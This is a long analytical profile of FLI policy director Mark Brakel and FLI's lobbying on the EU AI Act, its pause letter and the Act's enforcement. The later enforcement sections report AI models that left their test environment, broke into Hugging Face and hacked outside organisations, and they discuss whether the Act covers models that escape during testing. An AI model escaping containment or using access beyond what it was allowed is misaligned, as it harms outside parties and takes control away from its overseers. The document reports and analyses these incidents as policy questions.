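# Mark Brakel on the EU AI Act, international AI governance and autonomous weapons

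## Who Mark Brakel is, how FLI lobbies in Brussels and who pays for it

Mark Brakel is a former Dutch diplomat who directs global policy at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. He joined in 2021 to lobby the European Union on its AI Act, a law covering AI across the economy. His work has since expanded to international agreements on advanced AI and a treaty on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human decision. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others founded FLI in 2014. FLI is best known for calling, in an open letter in March 2023, for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI systems.

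Brakel worked in foreign affairs before AI. He studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and took a master's degree at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, according to his staff biography, the Future of Life Institute's *Mark Brakel*. In a recruitment post of January 2022, Brakel and Risto Uuk, then FLI's only other employee on EU policy, wrote that Brakel had also studied Arabic in Beirut, Damascus and Tunis. SCAI's *Mark Brakel* (2025), a contributor page, says he was a policy adviser for the Dutch government. He also served as a Dutch diplomat, working on Middle East policy in The Hague and at the embassy in Iraq. AIDAQ's *Mark Brakel*, a conference biography, says he helped develop an entrepreneurship programme for young Iraqis while at the embassy. It also says he ran for the Dutch parliament.

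Brakel joined FLI in May 2021 as head of European policy and later took charge of policy worldwide. He moved into AI policy because he thought he could be effective there and too few people were working on it, according to the news site NEWS.am's summary of a November 2022 Politico profile of FLI.

### How the EU makes a law, and how the AI Act sorted AI

The law Brakel had come to influence was then a month-old draft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly every EU law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then amend the proposal separately. In Parliament, one member (or two, for major laws) leads the work as rapporteur, negotiates amendments with the other political groups and takes a text to a vote of the full Parliament. In the Council, national officials negotiate under the chairmanship of the country holding the presidency,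 which rotates every six months. Once both have a position, negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission work out a single text in closed meetings called trilogues. Parliament and the Council must each approve that text.

The AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, the Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023, negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the law entered into force in August 2024.

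The procedure gives lobbyists many people to approach, some of them in national capitals. By early 2022 Brakel and Uuk had dealt with Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands and France, among others. The team thought France, Czechia and Sweden were especially important because they held consecutive Council presidencies.

The Commission's draft regulated AI as a product, much as EU law regulates machinery or toys, and sorted systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, including social scoring by public authorities and harmful manipulation through subliminal techniques. It listed others as high-risk, such as hiring, exam grading, credit scoring, policing and running critical infrastructure. Before selling a system for these uses, the provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) had to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it worked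 and make sure that a person could oversee it. Chatbots and deepfakes faced a lighter requirement that people be told they were dealing with a machine or faked material. The draft placed no new obligations on other systems.

The sorting depended on a system's "intended purpose", the use its provider had in mind. A program made to rank job applications was easy to sort, because hiring was on the list and the duties followed. But a large language model can rank job applications, write code, draft letters and summarise medical notes, and its maker sells it for no particular use. Without a listed purpose, the model was not high-risk and its maker had almost no duties. If a recruitment firm then built a hiring tool on the model, the firm became the provider and had to vouch for training data it had never seen and behaviour it could test only from outside.

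The Mozilla Foundation, which argues for covering general-purpose AI models, says the draft Act in effect exempted their developers from several of its requirements. The gap was easier to overlook in April 2021, when GPT-3, the OpenAI model that first showed a wide public what general-purpose AI could do, was less than a year old and ChatGPT was nineteen months away. FLI's main demand was that the Act place duties on the developers of these models.

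### The Brussels office

FLI opened its Brussels office in mid-2021. It had two people in January 2022 and three by the time of Politico's profile that November. Much of its reach came from publishing. FLI runs a website that tracks and explains the AI Act. Risto Uuk, who now heads FLI's European policy, writes a newsletter on the law that has more than 50,000 subscribers, according to his FLI staff page. The website's *About us* page names FLI as the owner and lists Brakel and Uuk as contacts for questions about both the law and what FLI wants from it.

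FLI reported spending €446,619 on EU lobbying in 2024, including staff salaries and the fees of a consultancy, Dentons Global Advisors. It volunteered the figure in a free-text field of the EU Transparency Register, which lobbyists must sign before they can do certain kinds of business with the institutions. Since September 2021, groups that declare themselves non-commercial no longer have to give a budget, so LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*, a data card on a comparable AI policy nonprofit, shows its lobbying costs as "None declared". FLI's entry listed six lobbyists, equivalent to 3.25 full-time posts. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend* gives these numbers from a check of the register dated March 2026, though its heading puts a dollar sign in front of the euro amount. The Future Society had four lobbyists making up two full-time posts in 2023, so FLI's team is large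 for a nonprofit in this field. FLI still spends far less than Google, Meta or Microsoft, which each declare several million euros a year.

Brakel also lobbies in Berlin. FLI's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (Lobbyregister, 2026), lists him, Tegmark and Anna Hehir as the three people who lobby there directly. For 2025, FLI declared zero euros of spending and 0.00 posts of staff time, which suggests that this kind of accounting hardly captures occasional meetings by people on a global payroll.

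### Who pays

Politico's profile introduced FLI as a lobby group backed by Elon Musk's money. Musk funded FLI's first grants to AI safety researchers with $10 million in 2015. At the time of the profile, he had just bought Twitter and was dismissing much of its staff while regulators watched, and Politico thought his link to FLI might make lawmakers nervous about talking to the group.

The emphasis on Musk as a funder was already out of date. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had given FLI cryptocurrency worth roughly $665 million. The gift made FLI one of the richest organisations in its field the same year it hired Brakel.

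On the *Finances* page of its website, FLI describes Buterin's gift as unconditional and says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. It takes no money from governments, Big Tech or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and it now lists Musk's AI company among those it would refuse. FLI's donors are separate from its decisions except for Tallinn, who has given money and also sits on the five-member board.

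Future of Life Institute's audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that FLI spent $46.2 million that year, up from about $17 million in 2024. More than half of the 2025 spending was grants to other charities. FLI received $45.23 million in contributions, of which $45.20 million came from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes FLI's executive director. All other donors together gave about $37,000. FLI describes its spending as drawn from "funds functioning as an endowment", yet its own net assets at the end of the year were only $4.3 million. The most likely explanation is that the Lightcone Foundation now holds the Buterin money and FLI draws on it from there.

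If so, no outside donor can make FLI change what it does by threatening to stop giving. More nonprofits should have that protection. But FLI could also lose all its small donors without having to change anything.

Politico reported that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to FLI over the AI Act. The large companies kept resisting, and in November 2023 Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* described them as lobbying fiercely to leave advanced AI unregulated. This is strong evidence that FLI was not a front for the biggest technology firms. It is weaker evidence about whether FLI's positions in Brussels followed its donors' interests, because Google and Microsoft were not donors.

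The donors' own holdings are a better test of industry influence. Musk had no company building large language models in 2022, but he founded xAI in 2023, and rules for general-purpose models bind it as they bind Google. In 2021 Tallinn led the first large investment in Anthropic, which makes the kind of model that FLI wanted the Act to cover. Buterin's fortune is in cryptocurrency. On the plainest reading, FLI asked for rules that would cost two of its three best-known backers money, though regulation could also suit a company that already advertises its caution, or a latecomer who wants the leaders slowed down. Industry is more likely to influence FLI through direct contact, which the donation policy does not cover. FLI says on its AI Act website that it "works closely with leading AI developers" in preparing its policy positions.

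People with very different fears and different funders also wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI, so donors are a poor explanation for FLI's position. In April 2023 a group led by Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, with Timnit Gebru, Alex Hanna and others, published a brief arguing that general-purpose AI must not be exempt from the Act. More than fifty people and institutions signed it. Only weeks earlier, Gebru had criticised FLI's pause letter for dwelling on imagined futures while companies did harm in the present.

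### Present harms and extreme risks

FLI does share an outlook with its donors, and Politico's criticism was stronger on this point. Its profile linked FLI to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many effective altruists count human extinction among the most pressing problems. Some people in Brussels feared that a group with those roots would draw lawmakers' attention towards unlikely disasters and away from harms already happening.

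The tie to effective altruism is easy to find. Brakel and Uuk advertised for their third colleague on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. They wrote there that FLI's first priority in Europe was to "mitigate the (existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence". On the AI Act website, which lawmakers and companies read, the first priority is to promote "the beneficial development of artificial intelligence". The second priority, regulating autonomous weapons, is worded identically in both places. Someone who knew FLI only through the website would not have learned that it was concerned about extinction, though the two texts may date from different years and any organisation adjusts its language to its readers.

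Brakel answered the charge in his interview with Politico by saying that the failures had already begun. "We've seen plane crashes because an autopilot couldn't be overruled," he said, and he blamed the storming of the US Capitol on an algorithm trained to maximise engagement. "These are AI safety failures today," he said, adding that the harms might get worse as the systems became more powerful. In his argument, these failures happen when a machine pursues a target that turns out to be a bad stand-in for what people wanted, and nobody can correct it in time. An extreme catastrophe would be the same fault in a more powerful machine, so on this view a legislator who deals with the fault now reduces both risks.

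Brakel's examples are weaker than his argument. He presumably meant the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. The software that pushed the planes' noses down was not the autopilot, and most engineers would not call it AI. It was not trained on data, but followed fixed rules and acted on readings from a single faulty sensor. In the Capitol example, recommendation algorithms may well have helped spread the belief that the election was stolen, but a sitting president was spreading it too, and Brakel's "because" goes far beyond what anyone has shown. Both cases show people losing control of an automated system, but neither makes it more likely that a future system will escape control altogether, which is what the sceptics doubted.

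Brakel's legal argument was stronger than his examples. In their *FLI Position Paper* for the trilogue, Brakel and Uuk (2023) cited the warnings that prominent AI researchers were then giving about advanced systems as a reason for a strong AI Act, one that would steer development away from "ongoing and growing harms". The phrase covers both present harms and future dangers, and addressing them in one law makes sense for much of what FLI wanted. A developer that has to test and document its model before sale may find both a bias against women applicants and an ability to write malware through the same procedure. FLI also worked on manipulative AI, an issue unrelated to extinction. Brakel thought that the Commission's ban left loopholes because it covered only "subliminal" methods, and by late 2022 Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs on the Act, was pushing for a broader ban.

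Kai Zenner, who advised the German centre-right MEP Axel Voss on the AI Act, saw FLI's lobbying first-hand. He told Politico that FLI's people were "rather pragmatic" and had legal and technical expertise. They were "sometimes a bit too worried about technology", he said, but raised many good points. His view fits FLI's record of discussing extinction within its own circle while talking to Parliament about the wording of the law.

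The criticism continued after the Act's adoption. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a September 2025 position paper from the Berlin advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp dispute the idea that work on present and extreme risks can coexist. They grant that each could inform the other in theory, but say this fails in practice once one side calculates expected value. Multiplying even a small chance of extinction by all the generations who would never be born, they argue, gives a figure that always outweighs any present injustice. They add that such catastrophes are convenient for AI companies because preparing for them does not threaten current profits.

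This is a fair account of how some philosophers reason, but it fits Brakel less well. His public case in Brussels did not rest on calculations about future generations, and the paper only lists FLI among the influential organisations in the field. Google and Microsoft also fought FLI's proposals, which counts against the point about profits, since they would hardly have bothered if the proposals cost them nothing. AlgorithmWatch is more persuasive on resources. A legislature has limited time and staff, and a group with hundreds of millions of dollars will get more of them than a digital rights organisation that has to raise its budget every year, even when both argue in good faith.

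American critics have attacked from the opposite side. In 2026 the New York Post reported a claim by the Bull Moose Project that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, had paid more than $611 million to political candidates, undisclosed-donor groups and AI safety organisations, including FLI. The complaint was that "doomers" would make America lose the AI race to its rivals. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a commentary on the blog Pixel Envy, called the Post's presentation deceptive. The audited accounts almost rule out the claim for FLI, at least in 2025, because its donors other than Lightcone together gave less than one junior salary.

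The argument in Brussels has moved from lobbyists to officials. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March for the regulatory news service MLex that many staff in the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose models, have links to effective altruism. He described a contest over which risks the office should pursue first, between their focus on catastrophe and an older tradition of AI ethics based on human rights. Even if a law covers both kinds of harm, as Brakel wanted, its enforcers may still have to choose between them when they decide which company to investigate.

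## The case for regulating general-purpose AI at its source

Brakel explains FLI's main demand for the AI Act with the example of a hospital that builds a chatbot on GPT-4 to handle contact with patients. In the Future of Life Institute's *Mark Brakel on the UK AI Summit*, a podcast interview he gave on 2 November 2023, he says that under the Commission's draft the hospital would be "liable for anything and everything that the system outputs", even though it might not understand what it had bought. Like the recruitment firm with its hiring tool, the hospital would be responsible for a model that only OpenAI could inspect or retrain. Brakel concludes that "the big players at the source of the value chain" should have to identify the model's risks.

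The hospital example is too broad. The AI Act is a product safety law, and other laws govern who compensates an injured patient. Many hospital chatbots would also have fallen outside the high-risk rules. If a chatbot only booked appointments, the hospital would have had to do little more than tell patients they were talking to a machine. The problem Brakel describes arises when the chatbot does medical work, such as judging which patients need urgent care.

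### From the 2021 feedback to the 2023 paper

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) raised the problem in its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* in August 2021, three months after Brakel joined. FLI's website credits the paper to the institute, while a set of student notes on the paper lists Brakel as the author. FLI expected future systems to be more general than GPT-3 and asked for "a complete risk assessment of all of an AI system's intended uses", along with foreseeable misuses. Nobody could complete such an assessment for a model with thousands of uses.

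By March 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had a more workable proposal. Its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), which listed Brakel as the contact, contained draft articles that legislators could insert directly into the law. Makers of general-purpose systems would have to meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". They would also have to assess foreseeable misuse and pass an outside check before sale. FLI argued that a single flaw in such a system, such as a bias against Muslims, would spread to every product built on it, and that one assessment at the source would spare hundreds of smaller companies from doing their own.

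Part of this argument came from ALLAI, a Dutch responsible-AI organisation, which had warned that small firms might find it technically impossible to make someone else's model comply. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022), which lists Uuk as the contact, added that European firms could lose access to the best models as a result and fall behind American and Chinese competitors.

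The Council was moving in the same direction, as Kohn and van Neerven (2023) recount in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* Slovenia, which held the presidency in late 2021, added an article stating that the Act did not cover general-purpose AI as such. France then proposed some duties for systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, and Czechia proposed the full set. The Council's final position in December 2022 left the details to later implementing rules. Parliament went further in June 2023 and wrote duties directly into the Act for "foundation models", the large models on which other products are built.

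### Five demands

Brakel and Uuk wrote their July 2023 paper for the negotiators who had to merge these two texts. They wanted to combine Parliament's duties with the Council's broader scope.

Brakel and Uuk first asked for a single category covering all general-purpose systems. Parliament had written duties for foundation models and added some for generative AI, which produces text or images. To show that these labels fitted badly, Brakel and Uuk applied them to three leading systems. They classed GPT-4 as a foundation model because other companies built on it, but as more than generative because it could also act as an agent. They classed Anthropic's Claude as only generative, and not as a foundation model, because Anthropic sold it only as a finished product. They put a question mark under "foundation model" for Gemini because Google DeepMind had not yet released it. They argued that if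 the duties depended on whether others could build on a model, its maker could escape those duties by temporarily denying European firms access.

They were wrong about Claude, as Anthropic had been selling access to companies such as Notion and Quora since March 2023. But the mistake rather helps their case, because two specialists had misjudged a leading model's status under the test they were criticising.

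The know-your-customer checks came from banking. A model's maker would ask business customers how they planned to use the model, check later that they were using it that way, and restrict or cut off access if it found a danger. Brakel and Uuk reasoned that the maker was best placed to notice a pattern of misuse across many customers. They also saw that the checks would show large AI companies the plans of smaller firms that might compete with them, so they proposed limits on what a maker could collect. The checks would do little to prevent misuse of a model that anyone can download, although Brakel and Uuk's definition of general-purpose AI expressly included open-source software.

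Brakel and Uuk also wanted a third-party conformity assessment, with an accredited outside body examining and certifying each system before sale. The Council would have let makers assess their own systems. Brakel and Uuk objected that these models develop abilities their makers did not predict, so the company that profits from a release should not be the only judge of its safety. The outside auditors would test for dangerous capabilities, including help with weapons, and for risks to society as a whole.

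The Council had also exempted any maker that excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had good reason to expect misuse. OpenAI could have written "not for medical use" in its terms and left the hospital with the whole burden. Brakel and Uuk asked negotiators to delete the clause.

Finally, they asked for an independent EU agency, so that 27 national authorities would not each enforce the Act differently. Developers would have to tell the agency their release plans for models still in development, and the agency would give approved researchers access to models.

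Brakel was blunter about testing in the podcast, saying of "evals", AI safety researchers' word for their tests, "I really hope that word dies very quickly." He argued that anyone can evaluate something and may measure the wrong thing, whereas an audit, as in finance, has an independent examiner, fixed measures and penalties for failing. He accepted that auditors would need the researchers' tests, but objected to relying on evaluators with no legal standing.

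His favourite regulatory tool was to make companies identify their models' risks and publish them. He said Facebook had known that its news feed harmed the mental health of young women and girls but had never told the public. He expected companies that had to publish such problems to work hard on them, mostly for fear of bad publicity but also because of legal liability. However, a company that must publish whatever it finds has a reason to look less carefully, so disclosure works best when an auditor also looks for risks.

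### The November 2023 deadlock

Negotiators had recently moved towards a tiered system with the strictest duties for the most powerful models, and Brakel sounded confident on 2 November when he said the Act had been "updated in that way". A week later, at a Council working group, Germany, France and Italy turned against binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. By the time the Future of Life Institute released the interview on 17 November, the rules he had welcomed were close to being abandoned.

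The three governments circulated their alternative the next day. Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) quotes them as calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Makers would publish a technical sheet on each model, covering its intended uses and the results of bias studies. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, sanctions could follow only after repeated breaches. The governments argued that the Act should regulate applications because the risk lay in how people applied AI. They also wanted to protect Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral, which feared that the rules would stop them catching up with American rivals.

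Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, made the argument more sharply in a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. "We don't regulate the C language because one can use it to develop malware," he wrote. Governments ban the malware instead. He thought a language model was a more abstract tool of the same kind, and that nothing in its behaviour justified treating it differently.

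The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied in *Protect the EU AI Act*, which names no individual author. It pointed out that OpenAI charges for access to its models, which makes them products like any other, and that few other products can give someone instructions for writing malware or building a weapon. FLI accepted that application developers must handle the risks of their own uses, but said that they cannot undo a bias in the original training data and that some testing is possible only on the model itself.

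FLI has the stronger argument in this exchange. A programmer who writes malware in C has to know how to write malware, whereas a capable model can supply that knowledge. Mensch is right that nobody can test a model for every use, but FLI had stopped asking for that in 2022.

FLI was less fair to the three governments when it said they wanted to exempt foundation models "from regulation entirely". They had proposed a compulsory code with delayed sanctions, which is regulation, though weak. FLI's specific objections to codes were stronger. It argued that companies could choose the parts they liked, that nobody would have a clear way to detect a breach, and that a company could leave, as X (formerly Twitter) had left the EU's code on disinformation.

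### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Small developers also worried that strict rules would favor large companies, which can afford to comply. A commentary from Brookings (2022) had already called the Council's plan for general-purpose AI unusual and harmful, mainly because it would cover open-source developers. When the podcast's host asked about companies capturing regulation, Brakel said he worried about it "somewhat" and compared AI with medicines. Anyone could once sell a potion and promise that it would regrow hair. Licensing ended that and left fewer sellers ("your grandma can't put out her potion anymore"), and he thinks society was right to accept that.

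The answer is candid, but medicine regulators can test whether a drug works against a named disease. AI regulators had no equivalent test in 2023, because a general-purpose model had no "intended purpose" and nobody had agreed what a safe result would look like. Europe might have given up some competition in return for a certificate of little value.

The documents behind Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* confirm that the largest companies had fought these rules. The worry is more justified for some specific demands. Brakel and Uuk themselves cited Microsoft and OpenAI as supporters of customer checks, and OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of independent audits before release. A large company can absorb the cost of either more easily than Mistral could.

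### What the Act adopted

In December 2023, negotiators agreed on two tiers of binding rules. Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), every maker of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though the duties are lighter for open-source models. Makers of models with "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm across society, must also test for that risk, reduce it, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

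| Demand of July 2023 | Adopted Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One category for all general-purpose systems | Article 3 covers such models however their makers sell them; Article 51 adds the upper tier | Mostly met |
| Know-your-customer checks | No such duty; Article 53 has makers inform customers instead | Rejected |
| Third-party assessment before sale | Article 55 has makers test their own models; Article 92 lets the Commission test them too | Rejected |
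| No exemption for makers who forbid high-risk uses | Duties for models apply whatever the terms of use; Article 25 keeps a narrower exemption for systems | Mostly met |
| Independent EU agency | An AI Office inside the Commission, which alone enforces the rules for models | Partly met |

The two tiers avoid the problem that Brakel and Uuk saw in Parliament's text, because a company cannot reduce the computing power used to train a model by changing how it sells the model. The definition in Article 3 also does not require large-scale data, a condition they had warned could exclude models trained in simulations.

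The hospital is better off under the Act, but less so than Brakel wanted. If the hospital turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking emergency patients, Article 25 makes it the provider of a high-risk system. The model's maker must give technical information to companies that build on the model. But the seller of a finished chatbot need not hand over its documentation if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, so part of the old loophole remains. No outside body will have certified the model. The hospital also won't have the public list of risks that Brakel wanted, because most of the documentation that Article 53 requires goes to the AI Office on request.

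FLI can claim some credit for the rules, mostly for its work before ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, days before the Council fixed its position, so France and Czechia had already accepted duties for makers. By then FLI had been asking for these duties for more than a year and had supplied draft wording. But FLI acknowledges in its own paper that Axel Voss, the German MEP, had already proposed a version of its idea. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) also records that ten civil society groups, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, made the same case in October 2022 in a letter that FLI published.

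ChatGPT probably did more than FLI did to turn the principle into detailed duties. Parliament wrote its article on foundation models only after millions of people had used one. The AI Now Institute's brief of April 2023 was well timed and came from people who distrusted FLI, which made the demand harder to dismiss as one group's obsession. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), leading MEPs cited FLI's pause letter that same month when they called for rules on powerful general-purpose systems. FLI's record on its five demands also suggests that wider support mattered. It succeeded where many others were making the same demands, and failed on customer checks and compulsory outside assessment, which were more distinctively its own.

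### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The Act gives little detail on how a maker should test for systemic risk. The Commission published a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 that sets out the method. Independent experts drafted it over several rounds with about a thousand participants. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the pause letter's best-known signatories, led a drafting group on reducing risks, but nobody from FLI chaired one. In November 2024, FLI sent the Commission feedback on the scientific panel of independent experts who can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model.

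Companies pressed for a lighter Code throughout. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that model makers had their own workshops with the drafters while civil society groups had far less access. A week before the Code was published, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend much of the Act for two years. Mistral then signed the Code, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

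That chapter restores part of what FLI lost in the Act. Signatories must use independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They must also publish summaries of their safety reports if this helps reduce the risk. Companies keep a good deal of discretion over both commitments, and an evaluator the company selects is closer to the "evals" Brakel disliked than to the audits he favoured.

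FLI's complaint that companies could walk away from a code no longer holds. Under Article 55, a maker of a systemic-risk model that rejects the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties. Meta, which rejected the Code, is still bound by the law. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

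Detecting a breach is harder. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan's earlier article, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to 高's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), Brando Benifei, who had led the Act through Parliament with Tudorache, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post.

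The AI Office has since become more active. It sent makers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a complaints tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers (FLI had asked for whistleblower protection in 2022) and another for companies that build on someone else's model. A firm selling chatbots to hospitals, for example, can now report a maker that withholds information. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

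Meanwhile, the EU has postponed much of the rest of the Act. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law from July 2026, cites late technical standards and unprepared national authorities as reasons for the delay. High-risk rules now start in December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, including medical devices. As of December 2026, OpenAI therefore has binding duties while the hospital's high-risk duties have not begun, which is the reverse of the arrangement in the 2021 draft.

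The Commission's first major case may depend on a question that Brakel and Uuk mostly missed, which is whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act is unclear on the question. Article 3 excludes models in research and development before they reach the market, but Article 55 tells makers to reduce systemic risks that arise from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. The outside assessment that FLI wanted would not have settled the matter, because it came just before sale, after these agents had done their damage. FLI came closest to addressing the problem with its least noticed idea, that developers should tell the regulator about models they were still building.

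## The pause letter, AI summits and international institutions

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The European Parliament was still writing its version of the AI Act at the time. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it asked governments to impose one if companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, companies and outside experts would write shared protocols to make such systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI did not ask for a halt to AI research in general, and it pointed to human cloning as a technology that society had already stopped. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, including Brakel, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

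The letter's plan for a pause was weak. FLI gave no way to measure whether a new system was more powerful than GPT-4, and OpenAI had not published how much computing power it had used to train GPT-4, so outsiders could hardly have checked compliance. Six months was also too short to set up the regulators, auditors and liability rules that FLI listed in the same letter.

Three weeks after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published more detailed proposals in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief with seven recommendations. It called on governments to require outside audits of powerful systems before release, control access to large amounts of computing power and create national AI agencies. It also recommended making developers of general-purpose AI strictly liable for harm, so that victims would not have to prove negligence. The other recommendations covered model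 leaks, funding for safety research and standards for identifying AI-generated content.

FLI singled out computing power because it tracks a model's abilities fairly closely and is easier to monitor than talent, data or algorithms. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and few companies make them. FLI cited an estimate that GPT-4 took about eight times as much computing power as the next largest model and about seventy times as much as GPT-3. Under FLI's proposal, a company would have to complete a risk assessment before using computing power on that scale. Governments would monitor data centres, cloud providers would check who their customers were, and software in the chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training.

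### What the letter did for Brakel

No major company paused. Meta released Llama 2 and Anthropic released Claude 2 that summer, and Musk announced xAI in July. In *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments* (2023), Brakel told the Euronews reporter Luke Hurst that FLI had not expected such a large response and had become known as "the letter organisation". He described the letter's effect on governments rather than on companies, and said the coming British summit gave governments a chance to step in where companies would not slow down.

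The clearest response came from twelve members of the European Parliament, who published *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* in April 2023. They disagreed with some of the letter's "more alarmist statements" but agreed with its main message that AI needed urgent political attention. They promised rules for foundation models and asked the presidents of the Commission and the United States to convene a global summit. FLI later called this "a formal reply from the European Parliament", but the twelve signed only for themselves. Both rapporteurs on the AI Act were among them, so FLI had reached the people writing the law.

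Brakel tended not to argue the point with officials who doubted that AI would ever match human abilities. He said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that most of the rules he wanted made sense even if AI never did, because any maker of a risky product should have to identify its risks. He also described a hypothetical nuclear war that begins when military AI misjudges a crisis over Taiwan, and he thought existing technology could cause such a war. This approach is a sensible way to win support for disclosure rules, but it does little for a pause, which appeals mainly to people who think the next model could be far more dangerous than the last.

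### The case for acting early

When Brakel joined FLI in 2021, many people in AI safety told him to wait. They wanted to spend several more years on research and bring in governments once systems became dangerous. Brakel found this "deeply frustrating". He wanted the work with governments to start long before then, because democracies need time to deliberate and governments have to set up departments and hire experts.

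The AI Act's timeline supports his point. More than five years passed between the Commission's proposal and the date it could first fine the makers of general-purpose models. At that pace, a law proposed just after ChatGPT's release would have reached the same stage in 2028.

The same delay also supports the argument that policy is too slow to matter. In those five years the technology went from GPT-3 to agents that broke out of a test environment. Brakel conceded that the world would have a massive problem if an uncontrollable system arrived before the rules, but he thought it irrational to give up on policy for that reason. He is right, provided other work continues alongside policy, as he said it should. Governments have faster tools, but these are easier to undo. In the week of the British summit, President Biden issued an executive order that made developers report safety tests to the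 government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

Brakel worried more about weak rules than strict ones. Once a law covers a subject, he said, legislators find it very hard to announce "oops, we've missed something really big" and start again, because a second law brings none of the attention or momentum of the first. He thought a law that proved too strict could be relaxed later, though some benefits would be delayed. His interviewer, Gus Docker, objected that regulations are difficult to get rid of. Brakel agreed but said a substantial risk of extinction made some delay worth accepting.

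Europe's experience since then supports Brakel on the first point. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules and has not added the compulsory outside assessments that FLI wanted. But if companies can usually get a strict law relaxed, passing one early achieves less than he hoped. The postponed rules are also still law, so Docker's worry about obsolete rules remains open.

The argument from extinction has a larger gap, because delay reduces the danger only if it covers every developer near the frontier. If the EU alone slows down, Europeans lose some benefits while an American or Chinese model remains as dangerous as before. Brakel also thought the losses would be small, because narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, could supply most of what people want from AI. That was easier to believe in 2023, before general-purpose models became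 useful in research. Slowing them now means giving up more benefits than he allowed for.

Gabriele Mazzini, the AI Act's main drafter at the Commission, made a different complaint to the Neue Zürcher Zeitung in September 2025: "Under the influence of alarmism and time pressure solid laws are not created." Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a blog post that draws on the interview, lists FLI's letter among the sources of that alarm. In this account, lawmakers should have started a separate process for general-purpose AI. Instead they added a section to a nearly finished law because they wanted something to show before the 2024 elections.

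The complaint is partly unfair to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose campaign for these rules began long before the letter. Silicon Continent concedes that the high-risk rules, which it dislikes most, came before the rush. But FLI did add to the pressure. It wrote in its newsletter, *Don't Look Up*, that the letter had "spurred on" the twelve MEPs. FLI can hardly take credit for the urgency without accepting some blame for the haste. A slower process might have caught gaps such as the Act's unclear treatment of models that escape during testing.

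### Bletchley and "responsible scaling"

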